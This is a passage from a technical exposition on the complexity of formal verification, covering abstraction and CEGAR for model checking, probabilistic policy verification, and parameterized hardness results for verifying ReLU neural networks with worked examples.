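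Every run of the original system then has a matching abstract run. If no abstract run reaches a forbidden state, the original system is safe. The abstraction over-approximates the system, meaning it may also allow runs that the original does not, so an abstract run that reaches a forbidden state may be a false alarm.

Predicate abstraction builds such a model from a list of true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates. It merges all states in which the same predicates are true, so $m$ predicates produce at most $2^m$ abstract states.

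Suppose the operator of the 30 pumps now has to switch them in pairs, and the constraint is that no more than ten may run at once. All pumps are off at first. The controls allow two more pumps to start only if fewer than ten are running, and two running pumps can stop at any time. The system is safe because the number of running pumps is always even, so at most eight are running when two more start.

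The single predicate "more than ten pumps are running" gives two abstract states. The abstraction has a move from the permitted state to the forbidden one, because starting two pumps when nine are running makes eleven. This gives a one-move abstract counterexample, which is spurious because the real system starts with no pumps running and can have at most two running after one move.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks whether the original system can follow the abstract counterexample. If it can, the violation is real. Otherwise, the method adds a predicate that excludes the counterexample and tries again. Here it could add "the number of running pumps is even". If an even number of pumps is running in a permitted state, two more can start only when at most eight are running, so at most ten run afterwards. The abstract model can no longer reach a forbidden state, so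 a model with four states proves the safety of a system that can reach about 36.5 million.

The predicate "no pump is running" also excludes the first counterexample, but it leaves another that passes through "between one and ten pumps are running". Refinement of a finite system always ends, but in the worst case it ends by reproducing the original system.

### Exact abstraction

A bisimulation is a relation between states that guarantees matching behaviour. Related states must be both forbidden or both allowed. If one can make a move, the other must have a matching move that leads to a related state. Merging related states gives a quotient, which is safe exactly when the original system is safe, so checking it produces no false alarms.

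For the pumps, we can relate any two states with the same number of running pumps, because both allow the same changes to that number. The quotient has 31 states, one for each number from 0 to 30, and the system can reach six of them. The quotient also gives the right answer if the limit drops from ten pumps to eight, a limit the system can exceed in five moves.

This works because the pumps are interchangeable. If pumps 7 and 8 must never run together, the quotient also has to record whether each of them is on. The 4 on/off combinations of these two pumps and the 29 possible counts of other running pumps give $29 \times 4 = 116$ states.

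If the full state graph is available, an algorithm can find the largest bisimulation in polynomial time. Deciding whether two systems of $k$ components each are bisimilar is much harder. Demri and colleagues proved that this problem is XP-complete with $k$ as the parameter. Since FPT is strictly smaller than XP, the problem has no FPT algorithm, whether or not P = NP. An exact abstraction is therefore most useful when the designer already knows of a symmetry in the system.

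### The size of the abstraction as a parameter

Checking a correct abstraction takes time polynomial in the abstraction's size, however large the original system is. But someone also has to establish that the abstraction is correct. This requires that whenever the abstraction has no move from $A$ to $B$, no member of $A$ can move to a member of $B$ in the original system. For a system described by Boolean formulas, verifying this for even one missing move is coNP-complete in general.

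A SAT solver can often do this quickly. With $m$ predicates there are at most $4^m$ pairs of abstract states, so the check takes at most 1,024 solver calls for five predicates, about a million for ten and about $10^{12}$ for twenty. Checking a system with a given list of predicates is therefore tractable in a weaker sense that De Haan and Szeider mention, in which an FPT algorithm may call a SAT solver $f(k)$ times.

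Finding the right predicates can be as hard as the original problem. Every safe system has an abstraction with at most two states that proves its safety, with the reachable states in one and all other states in the other. Deciding whether such an abstraction exists is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the system is safe, which is PSPACE-complete for systems described by formulas. A small number of abstract states helps only if the predicates are also easy to find and write down.

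Some sets of states have no short description. Many model checkers store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent Boolean functions compactly by sharing repeated parts, but these sometimes grow exponentially. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves, under standard complexity assumptions, that changing the data structure cannot solve this in general. Any structure that lets a computer check in polynomial time whether a state is in the set must grow faster than any polynomial for some systems and formulas.

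### Symbolic model checking

De Haan and Szeider (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Symbolic Model Checking of Temporal Logics*, studied systems whose moves are described by a Boolean formula. Checking such a system is PSPACE-hard even for a constraint as short as "always $p$". Their hardness proof uses a system that, like the 40-bit counter, has a single path through exponentially many states.

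They therefore also considered systems with a small recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. If this length is polynomial in the size of the description, constraints built from "always" and "eventually" have an FPT translation into SAT, with the length of the constraint as the parameter, even when the number of states is exponential. But if a linear-time constraint can also use "next" or "until", the problem is PSPACE-hard again, even for constraints of constant length.

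A small recurrence diameter is a strict requirement. If an operator can switch 30 pumps on or off one at a time, every combination is at most 30 moves from the start. But the operator can also go through all $2^{30}$ combinations without repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is $2^{30} - 1$.

### Local invariants

A verifier can sometimes avoid the joint states by examining each component with its neighbours. *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (Namjoshi, 2013) demonstrates this on the dining philosophers, a standard example in which philosophers sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and the constraint is that no two neighbours eat at the same time.

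Each philosopher is thinking, hungry, eating or putting down forks, and each fork is free or held by one of the two philosophers beside it. A local state combines one philosopher's state with the states of the two adjacent forks, so there are $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ local states per philosopher. The method starts with each philosopher's initial local state and adds those that can result from the philosopher's own moves or from a neighbour's moves with a shared fork, until it finds no more. In every local state it finds, a philosopher who is eating holds both forks. Since a fork can have only one holder, no two neighbours eat at once.

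Namjoshi reports that SPIN, a widely used model checker, runs out of space at about ten dining philosophers, while the local method checks 3,000 in about one second. The activities and fork positions of 3,000 philosophers have about $10^{3237}$ combinations. The local method's running time is roughly proportional to $N^2 L^3 D$ for $N$ processes with $L$ local states and at most $D$ neighbours each.

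The method can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. In another of Namjoshi's examples, processes share a lock that records only whether it is open. A process closes the lock when it enters a critical section and opens it when it leaves. The local analysis cannot rule out that one process leaves and opens the lock while another is still inside, although this never happens.

Adding a variable that records the last process to enter solves the problem. A process is then inside exactly when the lock is closed and the variable records that process, so two processes can't be inside together. An algorithm can look for such variables by analysing false counterexamples. In the worst case it shares every component's full state, and the check becomes a search of all joint states.

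### How errors accumulate in an MDP

An exact abstraction of an MDP may merge two states only if each action gives them the same probability of moving to every abstract state. This is rarely the case in practice, so approximate bisimulation allows the probabilities to differ slightly. Suppose that, for every state and action, the abstract model's probability of moving into any set of abstract states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. We can then run the two models side by side with the same strategy, so that whenever they are in matching states, they move to matching states with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, their probabilities of reaching a forbidden state differ by at most

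$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^H \leq H\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the difference is at most 1 per cent over 10 steps, 9.5 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. It can reach this bound, for example when a robot falls with probability 0.001 at each step and the abstract model sets that probability to zero. In the model the robot never falls, but the real robot falls within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, likewise warn that a policy robust at each step can still become unsafe as errors compound.

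Longer horizons therefore need finer abstractions. For a system with continuous variables such as position and speed, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an engineer divides the range of states into cells, chooses a representative point in each, and calculates the probabilities of moving between cells. If the error per step is proportional to the width of a cell, a horizon ten times as long needs cells a tenth as wide to keep the total error the same. With six variables, each initially divided into ten intervals, the number of cells rises from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$.

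An interval MDP tracks the error by storing a lower and an upper bound for each probability. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this for neural policies that choose their actions at random. For each abstract state, it calculates the lowest and highest probability that the network takes each action. The result is a guaranteed range, but it can be wide. If an abstract state contains states with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 per step, the range for the probability of failure within 100 steps is 9.5 to 26 per cent. Splitting the abstract state narrows the range but makes the model larger.

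### Learned policies

When a neural network controls a system, the possible moves depend on the network's output. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) include a move between two abstract states only if the network would choose the corresponding action in at least one concrete state within the first. Checking this with a constraint solver takes a lot of computation because each ReLU neuron adds a nonlinear constraint to the query.

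The constraint is an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so a counterexample is a set of runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. A counterexample may be spurious because the system cannot follow one of the runs, because the network would choose a different action along the way, or because the runs need different starting states. Two runs with probability 0.06 each together exceed a limit of 0.1, but if no starting state allows both, neither run violates the limit on its own.

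In their experiments, the method produced useful bounds on the probability of failure, while direct translations into existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes an earlier version for systems without probabilities. That version was the only method in the paper's experiments that proved any policy safe.

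Designers can make verification easier by training a policy that treats all states in a cell alike, so that a single evaluation of the network gives its action for the whole cell. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, 2025) reports that this gives tighter bounds on the probability of failure over longer horizons than the best previous method.

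*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) also uses cells. Its method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that fail verification. When the verifier finds a possible violation, ReachECO looks for a safer action in the cell just before it. If no action there can prevent it, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time, the search moves back another step. ReachECO then changes the controller's actions only in the cells it has selected.

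In an adaptive cruise control task, the method repaired five controllers and certified that they would never hit the car in front. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average, although the method was initially given only the states that counted as a collision. For a spacecraft docking task, it changed 3,309 cells in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour. This was less than 0.001 per cent of the cells, so there were more than 330 million in total.

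A third controller, for a car, had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, which shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The verifier found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO produced a certified controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the possible violation may have been a rare failure or a false alarm. All their test systems have few dimensions, and they consider systems with more dimensions the main challenge.

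Some models are small enough to check without abstraction. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) models intensive-care treatment as an MDP with 717 states and 25 actions. The model checker Storm can search the whole MDP and calculate the highest and lowest survival probabilities that any treatment policy achieves in the model.

### The model and the world

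A survival probability calculated this way applies to real patients only to the extent that the 717 states describe them accurately. Every proof in this section has the same limit, because it concerns a model, and the world may behave differently. A proof about a cruise controller on a dry road, for example, does not cover an icy road. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for a formal model of the decision problem as a limitation of verification by abstraction. For their guarantees, Kresse and colleagues assume that their calculations include every path the real system could take.

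One reply is that the model only has to include everything the world might do, not match it exactly. A model in which the brakes may slow the car by anything from 2 to 9 metres per second squared covers many road surfaces. However, a wider range causes more false alarms and may force the controller to drive more cautiously.

The bound for abstraction errors also applies to errors in the model. If the model's probabilities are within 0.0001 of the true ones at every step, the real probability of failure over 1,000 steps is at most 9.5 percentage points higher than the calculated one. Such accuracy is difficult to establish, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event has a probability below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent trials in which it never happens. An engineer may need to repeat these trials for many different situations.

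Engineers can also learn the model from data. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that learns a model with uncertainty in each transition and produces a policy with a certified lower bound on its probability of success. Engineers then don't have to write the equations by hand, but the data come from a simulator, so the guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy. A runtime monitor can also check the model's assumptions.

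Testing in simulation also depends on a model, but a proof at least covers every run of the model and requires engineers to state their assumptions. A proof is most convincing when those assumptions concern physical quantities with known limits, such as braking force. Assumptions about how people or other AI systems will behave are much harder to justify.

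## The input dimension and depth of a neural network

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a single linear formula on each. A verifier can therefore check the network region by region, even though the inputs are real numbers and can't be checked one by one like the states of a controller. The number of regions depends on the network's width, its depth (the number of layers) and its input dimension (how many numbers the network takes as input).

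### Linear regions

Suppose a network has two inputs and three hidden neurons, which compute $\max(0, x_1)$, $\max(0, x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. The output is the first plus the second minus the third. Each neuron switches between active and inactive along a line through the origin, and the three lines cut the plane into six regions:

| Region | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \geq 0$, $x_2 \geq 0$ | All three | $0$ |
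| $x_1 \geq 0 \geq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$ | First and third | $-x_2$ |
| $x_1 \geq 0 \geq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0$ | First | $x_1$ |
| $x_1 \leq 0$, $x_2 \leq 0$ | None | $0$ |
| $x_1 \leq 0 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0$ | Second | $x_2$ |
| $x_1 \leq 0 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$ | Second and third | $-x_1$ |

Three neurons could in principle have eight patterns of activity, but two of these patterns never occur. The third neuron can't be inactive while the other two are active, and it can't be the only active one.

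Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the constraint requires the output to stay below 1.5. Bounding each neuron separately gives an upper bound of $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$, which is too high to prove the constraint. Solving a linear program for each region gives a maximum of 0 in two regions and 1 in the other four, so the network satisfies the constraint.

With $d$ inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off across a hyperplane, a flat surface with $d - 1$ dimensions. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines, and 100 lines create at most 5,051 regions, although 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ conceivable on/off patterns. In general, $n$ hyperplanes can create on the order of $n^d$ regions.

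A second hidden layer divides these regions further. Suppose a neuron in this layer computes $\max(0, y - \tfrac12)$, where $y$ is the output in the example. Where $y = x_1$, this neuron switches along the line $x_1 = \tfrac12$, and in the neighbouring region, where $y = -x_2$, it switches along $x_2 = -\tfrac12$. Its boundary therefore bends where the formula for $y$ changes. The boundary cuts four of the six regions in two and misses the two where $y = 0$, so there are now ten regions.

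### Going through the regions

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer. For each region, the algorithm stores the inequalities that define it and the linear formulas for the next layer's inputs in that region.

1. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one region.
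2. In each region, every neuron of the next layer switches along a hyperplane. The algorithm lists the cells into which these hyperplanes divide the space.
3. It uses linear programming to find the cells that overlap the region in more than a boundary. Each overlap becomes a new region with its own formulas.
4. After the last hidden layer, it solves one linear program in each region for each inequality in the constraint.

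Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about $n^d$, where $n$ is the width. A network with $l$ layers has $l - 1$ hidden layers, so the running time is $n^{(l-1)d}$ times a polynomial in the input length. The table gives $n^{(l-1)d}$ for $n = 100$, and the time needed to solve that many linear programs at a million per second.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | $n^{(l-1)d}$ | Time |
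|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $10^4$ | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | $10^8$ | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | $10^{12}$ | 12 days |
| 10 | 1 | $10^{20}$ | 3 million years |

The formula overstates the count when there are many inputs. A single layer of 100 neurons with ten inputs has at most $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ regions, which would take about 225 days to check at a million regions per second. With 20 inputs, the maximum is $7 \times 10^{20}$, which would take 22 million years.

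Verification is therefore in XP with the product of depth and input dimension as the parameter.

### Cliques in a network with few inputs

In *Open Problem*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether verifying networks with one hidden layer is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the input dimension $d$. The 2026 paper proves that deciding whether such a network has a positive output for at least one input is W[1]-hard with $d$ as the parameter. The problem is therefore not FPT in $d$ unless FPT = W[1]. If a safety constraint requires the output never to exceed zero, any input with a positive output violates it.

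The proof starts from the version of CLIQUE that requires choosing one person from each of $k$ groups. Froese and colleagues build a network with one input per group and give each person a whole number. Setting a group's input to someone's number chooses that person. Suppose there are three groups of two people, with the numbers 1 and 2 in the first group, 4 and 8 in the second, and 13 and 21 in the third. The input $(2, 8, 13)$ then chooses one person from each group.

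The network adds up two kinds of functions. For each group, one function takes that group's input. It has a narrow spike of height 1 at each member's number and is zero elsewhere. For each pair of groups, one function takes the sum of their two inputs and has a spike of height 1 for every friendship between them. For example, if persons 2 and 8 are friends, this function has a spike at 10.

The second function works only if no other pair of people has numbers that add up to 10. The numbers therefore come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which all pairwise sums are different. If one group had the numbers 1 and 2 and the other had 3 and 4, the network could not distinguish the pair $1 + 4$ from $2 + 3$, because both add up to 5.

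With three groups, there are three functions of single inputs and three functions of sums, each at most 1, so their total is at most 6. The total reaches 6 if the three chosen people are all friends with each other, forming a clique. If there is no clique, at least one of the functions is zero for any given input, so the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 at the output therefore makes the result positive for some input exactly when there is a clique.

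Inputs between the whole numbers cause no false positives. The spikes for people extend 1/8 to each side, and the spikes for friendships extend 1/4. If two inputs are on the spikes of two people, their sum is therefore within 1/4 of the sum of those people's numbers. The friendship function is positive there only if the two people are friends.

Three neurons produce a spike at the number $a$:

$$8\max(0, x - a + \tfrac18) - 16\max(0, x - a) + 8\max(0, x - a - \tfrac18).$$

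For ten groups of 100 people, the network has ten inputs and at most about 1.35 million hidden neurons. Each neuron has only a few nonzero weights, all small, so restricting the network to sparse, small weights does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

Finding a clique of size $k$ translates into verifying a network with about $k$ inputs, so a verification algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than $d$ would also find cliques with an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. Such a clique algorithm would have contradicted ETH, so Froese and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that going through the regions is essentially optimal. ETH was refuted in October, and their conclusion now depends directly on the assumption that no such clique algorithm exists.

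Even under that assumption, Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could reduce the exponent by a constant factor, running in time $n^{cd}$ for some $c < 1$. For $n = 100$ neurons and $d = 10$ inputs, $c = \tfrac12$ would reduce $10^{20}$ to $10^{10}$.

Verification stays hard even when the check covers only a small neighbourhood of one input. The problem is still W[1]-hard for networks without constant terms. Multiplying all the inputs of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues used this fact in their 2024 paper on injectivity to prove that verification is coNP-hard on any set of inputs that contains a ball, however small. Their reduction keeps the number of inputs the same, so the W[1]-hardness carries over too.

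Approximating the largest output to within any constant factor is also W[1]-hard, because such an estimate is enough to determine whether the largest output is zero or positive.

### Adding layers

For every $l \geq 2$, deciding whether an $l$-layer network has a positive output is W[$l-1$]-hard with $d$ as the parameter. The levels of the W-hierarchy count layers of large gates in a Boolean circuit, and a layer of ReLU neurons can imitate a layer of such gates. Let $T$ be the sum of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1. Then

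$$\max(0, T) - \max(0, T - 1)$$

is positive exactly when at least one of the numbers is, like an OR gate. Similarly,

$$\max(0, T - m + 1) - \max(0, T - m)$$

is positive only if all of them are, like an AND gate. In the reduction, each of the network's $k$ inputs names one circuit input to set to true. The first hidden layer decodes these names and the later layers compute the gates.

Hardness for a higher level of the W-hierarchy is stronger evidence that a problem is intractable. If someone found an FPT algorithm for CLIQUE, networks with one hidden layer might become tractable, but networks with two would still be W[2]-hard. No one knows how much harder than W[1] the case of one hidden layer is. The best known upper bound is W[P], which contains the whole hierarchy.

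If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, so it is para-NP-hard with $d$ as the parameter. The proof encodes many choices in one number. If there are 100 items, numbered 0 to 99, the input 471,305 can stand for items 47, 13 and 5. The first hidden layer extracts 47 by counting how many of the multiples 10,000, 20,000, …, 990,000 the input has reached. The network then subtracts 470,000, and the second layer extracts 13 in the same way. Each choice takes one layer, so $k$ extra layers can extract $k$ choices from one input.

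When parameterized by depth, the problem is W[$t$]-hard for every $t$, even if $d = 1$. Designers can also divide the choices between inputs and layers. Ten inputs that encode ten choices each encode 100 choices in total, and reading them takes only ten layers. An exponent proportional to $l + d$ would therefore probably be too small, and the product of depth and dimension in the running time is hard to avoid.

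A second hidden layer also makes some easy questions hard. With one hidden layer, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a network's function is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Each neuron creates a bend along an entire hyperplane, and only neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel it, so the computer can check one hyperplane at a time. In the three-neuron example, the function bends downwards along $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, so it is not convex. With two hidden layers, a bend can stop partway along a hyperplane, and the question is W[1]-hard in $d$. Deciding whether a network ever outputs anything other than zero becomes hard in the same way.

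### Zonotopes

The question of whether a network has a positive output can also be stated geometrically. The zonotope generated by vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is the set of all sums $\lambda_1 a_1 + \dots + \lambda_n a_n$ with every $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ generate a square, and $(1, 1)$ alone generates the diagonal of that square.

The neurons of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms can be rescaled so that every output weight is 1 or −1. The weight vectors of the neurons with output weight 1 generate a zonotope $Z^+$, and the rest generate a zonotope $Z^-$. Since $\max(0, a \cdot x)$ is the maximum of $\lambda a \cdot x$ over $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the activations of the first group at input $x$ sum to the maximum of $z \cdot x$ over $z$ in $Z^+$, and those of the second group sum to the maximum over $Z^-$. The output is the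 first sum minus the second, so it is positive for some input exactly when $Z^+$ is not contained in $Z^-$.

In the three-neuron example, $Z^+$ is the square and $Z^-$ is its diagonal. The corner $(1, 0)$ of the square is not on the diagonal. The direction $(1, -1)$ separates this corner from the diagonal, because its inner product with the corner is 1 and its inner product with every point of the diagonal is 0. The network's output at the input $(1, -1)$ is also 1.

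Zonotope containment also matters in robotics and control, where a zonotope can describe all the states a machine might reach. A safety check can then test whether this zonotope lies inside a safe one. By the equivalence with networks, deciding whether one zonotope does *not* lie inside another is W[1]-hard with the dimension $d$ as the parameter. An exact method checks all the corners of the inner zonotope, which number on the order of $n^{d-1}$.

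*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time in every dimension. It either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the outer shape, or reports that the inner zonotope would fit if the outer shape were larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{d/\log d}$. No polynomial-time method can improve on that order if it can only test whether particular points lie in the outer shape. If the hidden constant were 1, the factor for 100 dimensions would be nearly 5, which is too loose for most safety margins.

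### An exception for injectivity

A ReLU layer is injective, meaning it never gives two inputs the same output, when the weight vectors of the active neurons in every region span all $d$ dimensions. Checking every region of a layer with $m$ neurons takes about $m^d$ steps. The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues takes $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial number of steps, so deciding injectivity is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in $d$.

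The algorithm searches for a region where the layer fails to be injective, and keeps a list of neurons that it assumes are active there. It looks for an input at which the listed neurons are active and every neuron that would add a new direction to the list is inactive. Such an input proves that the layer is not injective. If there is none, at least one of those other neurons is active wherever the listed ones are. Helly's theorem (1923) implies that this is also true of some group of at most $d + 1$ of them. The algorithm therefore has at most $d + 1$ neurons to try adding to the list next, just as the search for museum guards had two ends of a corridor to try.

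Each addition to the list adds a new direction, so a branch ends after at most $d$ additions. For ten inputs there are at most $11^{10}$ branches, or about 26 billion, however many neurons the layer has. A search for a positive output has no similar limit, because knowing that one more neuron is active may not bring the search closer to an answer.

The exception does not extend to deeper networks. Let $f$ be a network with one hidden layer, and add an input $t$. The function

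$$t - 2\max(0, t) + 2\max(0, t - f(x))$$

always rises with $t$ if $f(x) \leq 0$. If $f(x) > 0$, it rises, falls and rises again, so it takes some values more than once. A network that outputs $x$ together with this function is injective exactly when $f$ is never positive. It has two hidden layers, so deciding that such a network is not injective is W[1]-hard, and each further layer again raises the level by one.

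### Input-convex networks and Lipschitz constants

Input-convex networks have no negative weights after the first layer, so they compute convex functions. Engineers use them in optimal control, for example. A computer can find the minimum output of such a network in polynomial time, and so check whether the output ever falls below a limit. To check an upper limit over a box of inputs, it only has to evaluate the corners, because a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. The number of corners depends only on the number of inputs (about a million corners for 20 inputs), not on the network's width or depth, so this check is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the input dimension.

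The Lipschitz constant is harder to determine. It is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If it is 3 and sensor errors change the input by at most 0.1, they change the output by at most 0.3. For a ReLU network, it equals the size of the largest gradient across all regions, where the gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input. Without the restriction to convex functions, computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in $d$ for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is W[1]-hard in $d$ for networks with two.

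Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, illustrate the convex case with the same three neurons, but add all three. The gradients in the six regions are then $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$. They are the corners of a hexagon, which is the zonotope generated by the neurons' weight vectors. The largest is $(2, 2)$, and its size depends on how we measure changes in the input:

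| Measure of the change in the input | Size of a gradient | Constant in the example | Computing it for input-convex networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes ($L_1$) | Largest entry | 2 | Polynomial time |
| Straight-line distance ($L_2$) | Length | 2.83 | W[1]-hard in $d$ |
| Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | Sum of the entries | 4 | FPT in $d$ |

The sizes in the table ignore the signs of the changes and entries. A linear program can find how far the gradients extend in any one direction, even for a deep network. Finding the largest entry takes $2d$ such programs, one for each input and sign. Finding the sum of the entries takes $2^d$, one for each combination of signs. The length depends on infinitely many directions.

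Three groups independently proved the $L_2$ case hard in August 2026. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) covers only this case, while Das and colleagues and a group led by Yang Cao cover every measure $L_p$ with a rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Das and colleagues found the first versions of their reductions by giving language models fairly basic prompts.

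If an approximate constant is enough, the problem for one hidden layer becomes FPT again, because finitely many directions can approximate all of them. Dividing an estimate that is at most 1 per cent too low by 0.99 gives a safe upper bound. Froese and colleagues describe a randomised method that first replaces the zonotope with a similar one with only about $d \log d/\varepsilon^2$ generators for an error of $\varepsilon$. It succeeds only with high probability, so the bound is not quite guaranteed. Cao's group found a deterministic method whose running time grows with accuracy as $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$. For ten inputs, each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the running time by about 32,000. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable: unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm has a running time bounded by a function of $d$ times a polynomial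 in the input length and $1/\varepsilon$.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

A camera image can have a million pixels, but images of a level crossing vary mainly with the position of the train, the angle of the gate and the light. Researchers often assume that such data lie near a low-dimensional surface, and Froese et al. and Das et al. both give this as a reason to study small $d$.

If the permitted inputs lie exactly on a known flat surface, an engineer can reduce the network's input dimension before verifying it. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but two numbers determine all the inputs through linear formulas. Merging those formulas into the first layer leaves a network with two inputs and at most 5,051 regions instead of up to $2^{100}$.

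For a curved surface, the engineer could use a second ReLU network that turns a few numbers into an image, and check the two networks as one. The combined network has a small input dimension, but it has the layers of both networks. If each network has two hidden layers of width 100 and two numbers determine the image, the bound is $100^{4 \times 2} = 10^{16}$ regions, which would take about 300 years to check at a million per second. The hardness result for networks with a single input means that even a curve can be difficult to check if the combined network is deep.

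Real images lie near the surface but not exactly on it. If the permitted inputs include everything within some small distance of the surface, they contain full-dimensional balls, and the hardness results apply with the original input dimension. A check restricted to the surface would also miss many inputs that cause trouble in practice, since tiny changes to individual pixels can move an image off the surface and alter the network's output.

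Low input dimension is more useful when it comes from the system's design. A cruise controller that reads only its own speed and the distance to the next car has two inputs in any traffic. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, it has at most 500,501 regions, and a verifier that checks about a million regions per second can go through all of them in about half a second.

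## The width and numerical precision of a neural network

The width of a network is the number of neurons in its largest hidden layer. Its precision is the number of bits used to store each weight and each neuron's output. Verification stays hard if only one of these numbers is small. If both are small, a layer has few possible outputs, and a verifier can sometimes list them all.

### Narrow networks

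A network with one neuron per hidden layer is easy to check. Each layer computes $\max(0, ax + b)$, which either never decreases or never increases as $x$ grows, and a chain of such functions has the same property. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output is therefore largest at 0 or 1, so running the network on those two inputs is enough to tell whether its output can exceed a limit.

Two neurons per layer can produce far more complicated functions than one. For example, $2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 30 times gives a zigzag with $2^{30}$ (about a billion) linear pieces. But a large number of pieces doesn't prove that verification is hard, since it's easy to see that this zigzag never exceeds 1.

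Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, studied networks with a single input and asked whether any input makes the output zero. If zero is a forbidden output, such an input is a violation. Some of their results cover all inputs between 0 and 1, and others cover only inputs that encode a list of Boolean values:

| Width | Only inputs that encode Boolean values | All inputs from 0 to 1 |
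|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard.

### Many Boolean values in one number

Older hardness proofs translate a Boolean formula into a network with one neuron for each variable, so they need wide networks. The new proof stores all the variables in a single input, writing each as a base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false. If A is true and B is false, the input is 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. The simulation of Turing machines by repeated networks uses the same two digits.

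The network keeps this number $x$ in one neuron and a second number $p$, initially zero, in another. It checks the clauses of the formula one at a time:

1. It replaces $p$ with $\tfrac34 + \tfrac{p}{4}$. This puts a new base-4 digit 3 at the front of $p$, as a flag for the current clause, and moves the earlier flags back one place.
2. It reads the first digit of $x$. If that value makes the clause true and the flag is still 3, it subtracts $\tfrac34$ from $p$, which turns the flag into 0.
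3. It moves the digit to the end of $x$ and repeats step 2 with the next one. After all $n$ digits, $x$ is back to its original value and ready for the next clause.

At the end, $p$ has a digit 3 for each false clause, so $p$ is zero exactly when the values satisfy the whole formula.

Suppose the clauses are "A or not B" and "B or not A", and the input is 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which means that A is true and B is false. For the first clause, $p$ rises to 3/4 and falls back to 0 when the network reads that A is true. For the second clause, $p$ rises to 3/4 again and stays there because neither value makes the clause true, so the output is 3/4. If A and B are both true, the input is 5/16, or 0.11 in base 4, and the output is 0.

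These steps need three neurons per layer, two for $x$ and $p$ and one for intermediate results. They work only if the input encodes Boolean values. An input such as 1/2, which is 0.2 in base 4, might make the output zero even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

To detect such inputs, Bournez and colleagues start from a function that deletes the first digit if it is 1 or 3:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \text{if } \tfrac14 \leq x < \tfrac12, \\ 4x - 3 & \text{if } \tfrac34 \leq x \leq 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

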